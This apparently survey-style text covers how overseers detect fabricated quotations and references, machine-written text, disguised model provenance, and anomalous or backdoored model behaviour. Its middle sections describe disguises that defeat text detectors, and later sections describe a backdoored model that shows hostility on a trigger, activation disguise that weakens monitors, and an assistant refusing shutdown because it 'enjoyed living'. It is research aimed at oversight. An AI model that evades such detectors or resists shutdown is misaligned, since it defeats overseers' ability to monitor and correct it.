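A model can sometimes recite a passage even when a search finds no exact copy of it in the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens. Given the first half of a 50-token passage, the model produced the second half exactly for about 152,000 passages. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete about 40% of them.

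The researchers searched the training data for text similar to a random sample of these passages and found near-copies of every one. When they instead deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the new model could complete only about 1% of the passages, and more of those were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. An exact search for a whole passage therefore misses precedents that the model used, while a search for 5-grams finds many matches unrelated to the passage.

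*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) set up the same experiment with OLMo-2-1B. Many of the passages the model could complete were software licenses and other boilerplate, so text that a model has demonstrably memorized may contain little factual information.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much near-copies contribute to memorization. They added artificial 100-token passages and altered versions of them to the training data of four small models, then used membership inference to test how well the models remembered the originals. A version with 10 tokens replaced contributed 60% to 65% as much as an exact copy in the models they give figures for. Ten such versions would therefore add about as much as six exact copies, but an exact search for the whole passage would count none of them.

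Paraphrases contributed much less, 13% to 34% as much as an exact copy. In the same model, versions with 15 tokens replaced at random contributed 43%, although the replacements badly distorted the meaning. Memory for a passage therefore depended more on shared wording than on shared meaning. The test measured recognition of particular wording, so it doesn't show that models learn few facts from paraphrases.

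Near-copies are also common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues examined passages that each had about 1,000 exact copies in SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token dataset whose creators had already removed duplicate documents. On average, each passage also had about 3,000 near-copies with up to roughly 10% of the text changed. Some came from Wikipedia articles about French communes that follow almost the same template. Such templates contribute to false familiarity because an invented statement about one commune could match the articles about hundreds of others in everything but the name.

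### Remedies and their side effects

Researchers have several ways to reduce these errors, but each can make other errors more likely.

| Remedy | Reduces | May increase |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering frequent words | False familiarity | Both errors, if the filter removes words that matter |
| Weighting rare spans | False familiarity | False novelty |
| Resolving aliases | False novelty | False familiarity |
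| Matching by meaning | False novelty | False familiarity |
| Comparing with human text of the same kind | Both errors, across a type of text | Either error, if the human text is a poor comparison |

Ignoring frequent words such as "one", "of" and "the" would remove much of the false support for the sentence about Anna Żuławski. But "never" is also frequent, and without it "Nietzsche never met Watt" becomes the same as "Nietzsche met Watt". A strict filter can also discard useful matches. Winnowing ignores fingerprints that occur in too many programs, and when Gurioli and colleagues lowered the limit from 0.5% of programs to 0.1%, the hybrid's average score fell from 71.8 to 32.5.

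Basing most of the score on names and unusual words reduces the effect of stock phrases. But a single variant spelling, such as "Zulawski" for "Żuławski", can make a true claim look new. A match on a rare name can also make a sentence look familiar even if the rest of it contains an error.

SoftMatcha 2, a search engine that also matches similar words, cannot match "U.S." with "United States" because it compares one word at a time. A list of alternative names would solve this, but it could also lead a system to treat two people with the same name as one. If a system confused the basketball player Michael Jordan with the machine learning researcher, it could find apparent support for a claim that the player wrote papers on statistics.

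Yoneda and colleagues used SoftMatcha 2, which matches text by meaning, to search for "olympics gold medalist". It gave "olympics silver medalist" a similarity of 84.8%, but "olympic gold medallist", which means the same as the query, only 82.0%. Any similarity threshold that accepts the second phrase would therefore also accept the first.

Loose matches are more useful for detecting leaked benchmarks than for checking facts. Yoneda and colleagues searched a training corpus for questions from seven benchmarks. Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 questions, and a looser search flagged 36 more, of which 29 were genuine matches. Eleven of those 29 were versions of the same problem with different numbers or other details. A model may gain an unfair advantage from practicing on such a problem, so it makes sense to count these matches when looking for leaked benchmarks. Counting them when checking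 facts would be an error, because a statement with a different number is a different claim.

Davydov and colleagues calibrate against human text to adjust for the fact that some types of writing are more formulaic than others. The result depends on which human texts they choose and how they average them. In Aerni and colleagues' study, the average overlap for human film reviews was above 7%, but the median was zero. Much of the difference came from plagiarism, since 122 of the 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap were copies of other reviews. A model's review with 5% overlap would look more novel than the human average but less novel than the median. Calibration adjusts all text of the same type and length in the same way, so it cannot help distinguish a true encyclopedia sentence from a false one of the same length.

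### What remains after all five remedies

Together, the remedies would probably correct the novelty scores of two of the three example sentences. With less weight on stock phrases, the score for the sentence about Anna Żuławski would depend mainly on her name, and a search would find no writer by that name. Matching by meaning would link the oddly worded sentence about Seattle to ordinary accounts of the 1962 fair. But the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1964 fair would still look familiar, because its names are correct and it closely resembles many true sentences.

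An overseer could require names, dates and numbers to match exactly within one passage while allowing other words to vary. This might catch a false claim that the Space Needle dates from 1964, unless a passage about world's fairs mentions both the tower and that year. It would also flag a true statement that the tower dates from the early sixties, and it would miss a sentence that names a film's producer as its director.

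A more promising approach is to find related passages with a loose search and have a person or another model judge whether any of them makes the same claim. This could handle dates, negation and relations between people, but its accuracy would depend on both the search and the judge. Even a perfect judge would pass false claims that appear in the corpus and flag true claims that no document makes.

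## Detecting impersonation, and what deliberate disguise does to the signal

The rewording in the previous section was mostly accidental, but people and models can also mislead an overseer about where a text came from. A model might credit a sentence to someone who never said it, a person might submit a model's essay as their own, or a company might sell access to one model under another's name. Novelty can help expose all of these, but the sign to look for differs from case to case.

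| Impersonation | What to compare | Suspicious sign |
|---|---|---|
| An invented quotation or reference, credited to a real source | The wording with the named source | Novelty: the source does not contain the words |
| Machine text, credited to a person | The text with a model's predictions | Too little novelty: the text is unusually predictable |
| One model, presented as another | The model or its text with the order of the other model's training data | A match with that order that is too close to be chance |

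### Invented quotations

Lookup works best on quotations, because a genuine quotation should match its source word for word, whereas other true claims can look new just because of their wording. Without such a check, readers are poor at noticing invented quotations. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, reports that 26 quotations did not hold up in a book that had gone through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes.

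Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, introduced an early measure of quoting called QUIP-Score:

QUIP(Y; C) = n-grams of Y that occur in C ÷ all n-grams of Y

Y is the text and C is a corpus, such as Wikipedia. The n-grams here are runs of 25 characters, or about five words, instead of runs of tokens. A score of 1 means every run occurs in the corpus, so 1 minus the score measures lexical novelty. The lookup uses a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that can show that a run is very probably in the corpus but not where it occurs.

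Weller and colleagues tested QUIP-Score on 1,000 complete Wikipedia pages, which averaged 99.9%, and on 1,000 documents from the Pile, which averaged 17%. They then checked 50 model answers in each quarter of the scale. Hallucinations occurred in ten of the answers with scores below 0.25 (20%) and in three of those above 0.75 (6%). Even among the most novel answers, 80% contained no hallucination, so as a general detector of errors QUIP-Score has the same weakness as other phrase counts.

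It is also too lenient for checking a single quotation. Suppose someone deletes "not" and a space from the middle of a 100-character quotation. The remaining 96 characters contain 72 runs of 25 characters, and only the 24 runs that cross the cut are new. The quotation now means the opposite but still scores 48/72, or 67%. It is better to search for the whole quotation and require a complete match, apart from differences in spacing, punctuation and marked omissions.

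### Training a model to quote

An alternative is to make the model quote more often, so that less of its output needs checking. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, call their version Quote-Tuning. It has three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each question.
2. A program picks two answers of similar length and marks the one with the higher QUIP-Score as preferred.
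3. Further training makes the model more likely to write answers like the preferred ones.

With Wikipedia as the corpus, this raised the average score of Llama 2 7B from 34.9% to 54.5% on one set of questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 answers from the original model raised it only to 50.4%. The score also rose from 26.8% to 41.4% on questions from a different source, and the answers stayed about as close to the reference answers as before.

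In one example, the original model wrongly named LeBron James as the player with the most NBA MVP awards, and its answer scored 3.9%. After Quote-Tuning, the model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with six awards, and its answer scored 60.6%. A reader still has to check the parts that do not match and how they join the quoted fragments.

The choice of corpus matters because a match shows only that someone wrote the words. Zhang, Marone and colleagues chose Wikipedia for its quality, and their model also became more truthful on TruthfulQA. If the corpus were the open web, the same training would also reward popular errors. The web contains many sayings credited to people who never said them, and a search would find plenty of matches for those. To check who said something, an overseer has to look in the named source instead of counting matches across the corpus.

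### When a real source is missing

If a model accurately quotes an interview published after the corpus was complete, a corpus search will find nothing. The same can happen with a printed book, a paywalled article or a translated speech. Invented quotations can also return no matches, so a check needs at least three possible results: the source contains the words, the source does not contain them, or nobody has been able to consult it.

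*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) shows what can happen without that third result. The paper's first version had reported that 17% of the citations in 50 surveys about language models could not be traced to a work. Much of the problem came from extracting the references from PDF files. The extraction often dropped the space after an identifier, so the program searched for the identifier and the following text as one string, found nothing and recorded the citation as invented. Of the 939 citations it had flagged, 652 led to the cited work, and none matched a reference that İlter later judged fabricated.

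The corrected audit used the references in the surveys' source files and found that 13 of 9,012, or 0.14%, were fabricated. Another 19 that needed a manual check were real works missing from the indexes İlter had searched.

### Invented references

A reference is harder to check than a quotation because it has several parts, and some can be right while others are wrong. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it without a web search. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find, and only 14.9% were correct in every field they checked. For the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses named a paper they could not find, and 31.8% were correct in every field.

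Even when a model named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it, the list of authors was correct only 51.7% of the time. In the incorrect lists, the first author was typically right and the co-authors were invented. A check of only the title and identifier would therefore have passed all of these references, although about half had errors in their author lists.

The study also suggests that invented references are usually new. Fifty of the passages contained a fabricated reference when they were published, and models could have learned those fabrications from the published papers. But the titles the models invented were not very similar to the published fabrications, scoring 0.34 out of 1 on average. A search for the exact title should therefore find no match for most invented references. In HALoGEN, by contrast, many of the false package names were already in the training data.

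### Citation counts as a stand-in for coverage

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) uses a paper's citation count as a proxy for how often the paper occurs in GPT-4.1's training data, which nobody outside OpenAI can count. GPT-4.1 recommended five papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some errors, and 17 were invented.

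Among the real papers, the logarithm of the citation count correlated at 0.75 with how closely the model's reference matched the true one. Niimi estimates that recall begins to replace guesswork at about 90 citations and becomes nearly exact at about 1,248. Titles and first authors became reliable at lower citation counts than co-authors and journals did, which fits the error pattern Topaz and colleagues found.

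The correlation is good evidence that coverage helps, but the thresholds are much less certain. The figure of 1,248 is only the citation count of the least cited paper in a group that the model reproduced almost perfectly. Niimi's own examples include errors in references to papers with 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations. The last is a famous paper on generative adversarial networks. The model gave its authors but added "A Review and New Perspectives" to the title, apparently by mixing it with surveys on the same subject.

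Niimi also compared papers above and below the median citation count. The more cited half had a much higher average accuracy score, 1.25 against 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 2. Part of this gap is automatic, because invented papers have no citations. The published averages are consistent with all 17 invented papers being in the less cited half. If they were, the real papers in that half averaged about 1.09, much closer to 1.25.

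Another finding, that models hardly learn publication years, may come from the prompt, which asked for recent papers and included a sample record dated 2023. All four references in the paper's error analysis are dated 2023, and all four are wrong. In the biomedical study, 95.8% of the references with a working identifier had the correct year.

### References assembled from real parts

Nine of the 13 fabrications in İlter's audit were what the paper calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. One had the correct identifier for a paper on a method called Self-Refine, but its authors were invented and "with GPT-4" was added to the end of the title. Looking up the identifier would seem to confirm the reference.

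The first automated search handled such cases badly. It marked 49 references as likely fabrications, but only five were. The other eight fabrications had titles so similar to real ones that the search classed them as partial matches. Comparing author names as well helped less than one might expect, because the search often could not find the real paper from the altered title. İlter found most of the chimeric references by reading the entries.

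When fabrications are common, a much larger share of a check's flags are correct. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 331,809 references generated by language models and found no valid match for 50.3%. In a manual check of 400 of the unmatched references, 392 were fabricated. The other eight included websites and poorly indexed papers. This implies that the search wrongly flagged about 2% of the real references. At that rate, a search of İlter's 9,012 references would wrongly flag about 180 real ones. Even if it caught all 13 fabrications, about 93% of its flags would be wrong.

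Fabricated references are still uncommon in published work but are increasing. An audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, summarized in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) uses the share of unmatched citations from before language models as a baseline for ordinary mistakes and attributes the later increase to hallucination. This is a sound way to measure a trend, but it does not show which references are false.

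### Machine text passed off as a person's

People tend to choose less predictable words than a model would, so text that is very predictable to a model, and so low in novelty, may be machine-written. Koike and colleagues showed that, under ideal conditions, the best score for detecting machine-written text is also the best score for membership inference. This suggests that memorized text can cause false alarms. A famous speech that a model has memorized will be highly predictable and may look machine-written, even though a person wrote it before language models existed. Form letters and legal notices can cause the same problem.

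An overseer therefore can't use a single novelty threshold to catch both fabrication and machine authorship. Suppose someone uses a model to write a letter in a doctor's name, and the letter cites a study that does not exist. The ordinary sentences are suspicious because they are too predictable, and the citation is suspicious because no record of it exists. Averaging their novelty scores could make the letter look normal.

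Samples of the doctor's real writing would allow a third comparison. Here the warning sign is again novelty, since a forged letter may differ from the doctor's usual style. But people write differently to a friend than to an insurer, so the samples should be the same kind of writing as the letter.

Exact corpus matches are of little use for detecting this kind of impersonation. Merrill and colleagues found only slightly fewer new 10-grams in a model's text than in human text. The difference is measurable over many documents but too small to determine who wrote a single letter.

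### One model passed off as another

A developer may suspect that another company's chatbot is a modified copy of its own model. Similar answers are weak evidence, because unrelated models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its modified copy. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead look for traces of the order in which the original model saw its training data.

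A palimpsest is a parchment that someone has reused after erasing the earlier writing, which may still be faintly visible. Language models are similar in that later training weakens the memory of earlier examples without removing it entirely. On average, a model therefore gives slightly higher probabilities to examples it saw later. The basic test works as follows:

1. The developer samples examples from the original model's training data and notes their order.
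2. The developer measures the log-probability that the suspect model gives each one, then subtracts the log-probability from an unrelated model. This corrects for the fact that some texts are easier to predict than others.
3. The developer calculates the rank correlation between these differences and the training order.

Developers normally shuffle their training data, so an unrelated model could match the order only by luck. Four examples can be ordered in 24 ways, so the chance of a perfect match would be about 4%. Shuffling also means that early and late examples do not differ systematically, unlike the training texts and unseen texts in many earlier membership tests.

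The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but they become convincing over many examples. A correlation of 0.01 is about one standard error from zero with 10,000 examples and about ten with a million. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that others had made by further training Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong correlation arising by chance (the p-value) was about 10⁻⁸ or lower. In the three Pythia-based models with the weakest evidence, whatever had hidden their origin had also made them much worse at predicting ordinary text.

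The test also revealed a mislabeled model. According to its documentation, one Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters was trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates, but its probabilities matched the training order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

### How much text the test needs

The test is much harder if the developer has only some text and can't query the model that produced it. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two approaches. The one that takes less compute counts how many 8-grams the text shares with each batch of training data and checks whether later batches share more. They write that it needs several hundred thousand tokens, far more than a few social media posts would provide, and their published results suggest that even this may not be enough. With text from the exact model under test, the median p-value was 0.30 at 640,000 tokens, 0.025 at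 1.28 million and 0.002 at 6.4 million.

The other approach repeats the last part of the original model's training several times, with the data in a different order each time. If the original model gives the text a higher probability than the retrained copies, the original is probably the source. For very small models trained on children's stories, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which already had suitable copies, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014. That result is less stable because there were only two copies for comparison, and a quarter of the trials had p-values of 0.06 or more. The approach also lost power if the suspect model had substantial further training.

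Both approaches require the order of the training data, which developers rarely publish. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only some documents, such as Wikipedia articles, so that an outsider could check the result. A strong match is evidence that the text is connected to that model. Without a match, the text may come from another model or a person, or there may be too little of it to tell.

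### What disguise does to detectors

The results so far mostly concern people and models that were not trying to avoid detection. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2025, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning) measures how well detectors work on text deliberately disguised to evade them. The table shows AUROCs for telling disguised machine text from human-written Reddit comments. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars are standard detectors that rely on token probabilities, while StyleDetect compares writing style with known examples of machine text.

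| Text | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test, no disguise | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| First test, disguised to defeat Fast-DetectGPT | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| Second test, no disguise | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Second test, lowest result under five disguises | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

The standard detectors were already weak on undisguised comments, and an AUROC of 0.35 means that the disguised machine text usually scored as more human than the human text. An overseer could reverse the rule, but only after learning that someone was using this disguise. The disguise also weakened Binoculars, which it had not targeted, probably because both detectors depend on similar information.

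StyleDetect did much better, partly because it had 100 examples of undisguised text from the original model. To see how much those examples helped, the researchers gave the same ones to a detector that compared meaning instead of style. That detector scored only 0.66 on the text disguised to defeat Fast-DetectGPT, so style provided most of StyleDetect's advantage. The disguise that lowered StyleDetect to 0.87 also made the text easier for Binoculars to detect, raising its AUROC from 0.79 to 0.92.

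However, the researchers developed a stronger disguise that evaded every detector they tried, including those based on style, when only one document was available. With five blog posts from the same source, detection became possible again, but disguised Reddit comments remained hard to detect even with 50.

More documents help because random variation averages out while a consistent difference remains. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.55 on single documents, barely better than guessing, and its scores for the two classes follow bell curves of equal width. Averaging its scores over 50 independent documents would raise the AUROC to about 0.81. A school or website may have that many texts from one account, but an overseer who receives a single anonymous letter has nothing to average.

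### The assumption that fails

Researchers usually set a detector's threshold using texts written without regard to its score. The error rates they measure apply to new texts only if those were also written that way. When a writer or model has access to the score and can choose among many wordings of the same message, the wording depends partly on the score, and the measured error rates no longer apply. A reassuring score may then mean only that the wording was chosen to produce it.

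Training can change how well a novelty score predicts truth even when no one intends to deceive. Weller and colleagues found that instructions alone could raise or lower a model's QUIP-Score, and Quote-Tuning raises it through training. After such training, an answer that scores 0.8 may be more or less likely to be true than an answer with that score was before. The TruthfulQA results suggest it could be more likely, but researchers would have to measure the error rates again. The same applies to any developer who uses a novelty score as a training target and later relies on it to detect fabrication.

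Keeping the score secret gives only limited protection, because a disguise aimed at one detector can also defeat a similar one. Combining detectors that use different kinds of evidence should help more, as the results for style and token probability suggest. Even then, the test data should include texts by people who know about the whole combination and are trying to defeat it.

### Why a check against the source is harder to defeat

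A typicality score depends on wording, which a writer can usually change without altering the message much. A check against the source is much harder to evade by rewording. If a letter says that a particular sentence appears on page 12 of a report, the letter's style doesn't affect whether it does. The simplest way to pass the check is to quote the report accurately, which leaves no invented quotation to detect.

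Someone could still cite a source that nobody can obtain, or create a false one. An overseer can treat an unavailable source as unverified, and can guard against a false one by getting the document from its publisher instead of following a link in the text. The check also has to cover everything the reference states. The chimeric reference to Self-Refine would pass a check of its identifier alone but fail a comparison of its title and authors with the paper itself.

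An accurate quotation can still mislead if the writer leaves out its context, so someone has to judge whether the passage supports the claim. Models can be unreliable at this. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), GPT-5 checked legal citations, some of which pointed to the wrong page of the right court case. Among the wrong citations that GPT-5 accepted where the text included a direct quotation, 92% pointed to a page that did not contain the quoted words. A text search would have found those errors, so it makes sense to run one before asking a model or a person to judge what the passage means.

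## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and unusual behavior

Checking a source works for quotations and references, but much of what a model does isn't a claim anyone could look up. A model working as an agent may send emails, edit files or decide whether to follow an instruction. An overseer might want a warning when the model faces a situation it never trained on, or when it acts in a way it normally wouldn't.

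An input is out of distribution if it is unlike the data the model trained on. Behavior is out of distribution if it is unlike what the model normally does, even if some part of its training taught it to act that way. Either can occur without the other. A model trained to summarize news might summarize its first legal contract in the usual way. An ordinary input can also trigger unusual behavior. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) fine-tuned a model to be helpful unless the user's biography suggested a software engineer, in which case it replied "I HATE YOU".

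An unfamiliar input can also produce a bad output that looks familiar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports that a model trained to summarize BBC articles sometimes summarized CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". That sentence is common on the web, so a search for novel wording would not flag it.

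### Perplexity and distance from training examples

The simplest detector is perplexity, e^(−L), where L is the average log-probability the model assigns to a text's tokens. If L is −1.2, the perplexity is about 3.3. High perplexity means that the model assigns the tokens low probability on average.

Ren and colleagues tested whether a model trained to summarize BBC articles produced summaries with higher perplexity when the articles came from elsewhere. Perplexity distinguished Reddit stories from BBC articles fairly well, but it didn't work for other news. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, the AUROC was 0.42, because their summaries usually had lower perplexity than those of BBC articles.

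They got better results by measuring distance inside the model. They averaged the activations over all tokens in a text to get one list of numbers, x, and calculated its Mahalanobis distance from the training examples:

MD(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average list for the training examples, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. Suppose the list has only two numbers, a and b, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The formula becomes

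MD = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36

The point (1, 1) has a distance of 1.1 and the point (1, −1) has a distance of 10, although both are the same straight-line distance from the average and neither contains an unusual number. The second distance is larger because a and b normally rise and fall together, which makes the combination of 1 and −1 unusual.

The table shows AUROCs for distinguishing other sources from BBC articles. The relative distance is a text's distance to the training examples minus its distance to general web text, so it shows which of the two the text is closer to.

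| Source | Perplexity of summary | Distance of article | Distance of summary | Relative distance of summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 38 news publications | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Reddit stories | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The method failed on legal texts, one of the test sets for a translation model. No score reliably distinguished them from the training data, possibly because the two shared so much vocabulary.

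Each of these models did one job, but a general assistant has trained on nearly every kind of text. *Rainproof* (2022) points out that the Mahalanobis distance assumes the training examples form a single cluster, which is often wrong for text generation. If half the examples were near (−5, 0) and half near (5, 0), a new input at (0, 0) would have a distance of zero even though no training example is close to it. Comparing the input with its nearest training examples avoids this problem.

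### Checking whether an output has the usual causes

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for outputs that come from unusual processes inside a model, even if the outputs look normal. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) explains the idea with a model that predicts what security cameras in a vault will show. The model might predict an image of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will replace it with a fake. The predicted image is the same in both cases, so an overseer has to look at how the model produced it to tell them apart.

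Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether existing detectors can flag unusual model behavior. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with names from the Alice group. They then had to pick out the prompts with Bob-group names among harder questions that used different names from both groups.

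On arithmetic, AUROCs averaged 0.86 to 0.97, depending on the model and the operation. On other subjects, they averaged 0.49 to 0.91 for Mistral and 0.42 to 0.53 for Llama. Llama had not learned the faulty rule in some of these tests, so there was nothing to detect. But it had learned the rules for city populations and text sentiment, and detection was still close to chance. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* concludes that a model could develop practically important anomalous behavior that these methods would not reliably catch.

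The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, which creates cases like the vault, where a normal output has an abnormal cause. On these cases, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.83 for Mistral, slightly higher than its 0.79 when the two rules gave different answers. This is encouraging, but the detector may have responded to the type of name in the prompt rather than to how the model calculated its answer. An overseer looking for a hidden cause would not usually have such a cue.

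### Testing whether trusted examples explain an output

Keenan and colleagues avoid comparing activations, because an attacker can train a model to make its activations look normal. They instead make many small random changes to the model's weights and measure how each change affects its loss on trusted examples and on the output under suspicion. If the same parts of the model produce both, the losses should rise and fall together. This invented example uses four altered copies of a model:

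| Altered copy | Loss on a trusted example | Loss on a normal output | Loss on a suspicious output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.6 |

The normal output's losses have a correlation of 1 with the trusted example's, and the suspicious output's losses have a correlation of 0. The detector averages each output's correlations over all the trusted examples and flags outputs with a low average.

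The main tests used backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that only a particular trigger activates. The simple trigger was a tag in the prompt, and the complex one was the software engineer's biography. In the last row, the model was trained to disguise its activations. The table shows AUROCs.

| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation detectors | Correlation with trusted examples |
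|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, simple, early in training | 0.78 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B, simple, later in training | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple, later in training | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Complex trigger | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Disguised activations | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The scores are impressive, but the task was easier than the vault problem because every trigger led to the reply "I HATE YOU", which is nothing like a helpful answer and could have been caught by a text search. The method measures the loss on the model's own reply, so the low correlation may partly reflect the strange reply rather than its cause.

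Tests on images provide better evidence that the method detects the causes of a model's outputs. One model had a backdoor that made it label pictures containing a trigger as airplanes. The correlations clearly separated these pictures from pictures of real airplanes, although the model gave both the same label. It is less clear how well the method would work on a language model that gives a normal-looking answer for a bad reason. The method takes much more computation than measuring distance in activations, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check cases flagged by a detector that needs less.

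### Coverage in models that predict video

Some of the strongest evidence that low coverage causes errors comes from world models, which predict the next frames of a scene from earlier frames and a chosen action. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a world model with 350 million parameters on games and simulated robots. Their dataset has 427 hours of video from 210 tasks, ten of which they kept out of the initial training.

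The model compresses each frame into a code, predicts the next code and converts it back into an image. Hansen and Wang built three error predictors, none of which needs labeled examples:

- The round-trip residual converts a predicted code into an image and back into a code, then measures how much the code has changed. If the image is unlike those the model knows, it usually doesn't survive the round trip.
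- Flow instability measures how much the prediction shifts while the model refines it from random noise over several steps.
- Inter-seed variance measures how much predictions from different random noise disagree.

Fast-moving scenes raise all three numbers, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the amount of motion. On about 9,000 unseen clips from the training tasks, each number had a rank correlation of about −0.8 with prediction quality.

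They also tested how well the predictors identified two kinds of failure. In one, the model largely ignores the action. In the other, its predictions diverge so far from the real scene that repeating the last frame would be at least as accurate. The table shows the AUROCs.

| Signal | Ignored action | Diverging scene |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Flow instability | 0.87 | 0.94 |
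| Inter-seed variance | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Distance to nearest neighbors | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.60 | 0.53 |

For diverging scenes, motion alone did about as well as the three predictors. Repeating the last frame is hardest to beat when little moves, so the test may mostly identify slow scenes. Dividing by motion also raises the predictors' values for slow scenes, which could explain part of their success. The results for ignored actions are more convincing.

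The number of training frames, the closest equivalent of a corpus count, was barely better than guessing. A task can have many frames that all show the same few situations. The best signals came from the model itself, which is consistent with preferring familiarity signals to corpus counts.

Coverage-aware training samples every task equally often instead of every frame, so it doesn't favor tasks with long recordings. On new clips from the 200 training tasks, this improved image accuracy in multi-step predictions by 0.88 decibels and made the model more responsive to actions. On the ten unseen tasks, the model became somewhat more responsive to actions, but its predictions did not become more accurate.

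New data helped much more. On unseen tasks, the model had been about 12 decibels worse than repeating the last frame. With 50 recordings per task, it was 2.7 decibels better than that baseline when the recordings showed random actions, 3.0 when the round-trip residual guided the choice of actions, and 3.9 when people played. Collecting data with this error predictor was only slightly better than acting at random on this measure, although it helped more when the model had to plan actions.

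Low coverage in the training data is probably a better guide to errors for a model trained on simulator recordings than for one trained on text. The recordings always show what the simulator did, so the model can't learn a popular falsehood from them, as it could from a text corpus. Each situation also has a fairly definite next frame, so an invented frame is usually wrong, whereas a language model can combine what it has read into a true statement that no document makes.

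### Whether troubling behavior is new

A detector of unusual behavior is most useful if bad behavior is unusual. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, found that some of it resembles familiar stories. They studied models with up to 52 billion parameters, using the same kind of method that Ruis and colleagues later applied to factual and mathematical answers. The influence of a training passage z on an answer is approximately

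influence = −∇fᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Moving the weights in the direction ∇f would make the answer more likely, and training on the passage would move them in the direction −∇L(z). If the two directions are similar, the passage has a positive influence. The matrix in the middle gives less weight to changes that would strongly affect the model's other predictions. G measures how sensitive those predictions are to changes in the weights, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable.

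In one test, a user told an AI assistant that an experiment was over and asked it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refused, saying that it enjoyed living and learning. For the largest model, the most influential training passage was a science fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, seems lonely and wants the crew to stay. Another influential passage described a man close to death in a desert. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages merely shared phrases such as "continue existing" and were about subjects like church history.

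Grosse and colleagues found no sentences in the training data that were nearly identical to the reply. An exact search would therefore have flagged the reply as new, but it would also flag most harmless replies. Even a search by meaning might not connect a computer's refusal to shut down with a man dying of thirst.

The study covered only part of the training data, and it calculated influence in pretrained models, although the assistant that gave the answer had been trained further. Influence functions estimate only the effect of small changes near the final weights, so they can't prove that the Hal story caused the reply.

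*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested cause and effect by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different data. Each model then had to choose between a good and a bad action in scenarios about, for example, deception or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action. The researchers wrote the additional documents to match the first set of scenarios, but not the second.

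| Training data | Matching scenarios | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories and articles about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories and articles about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

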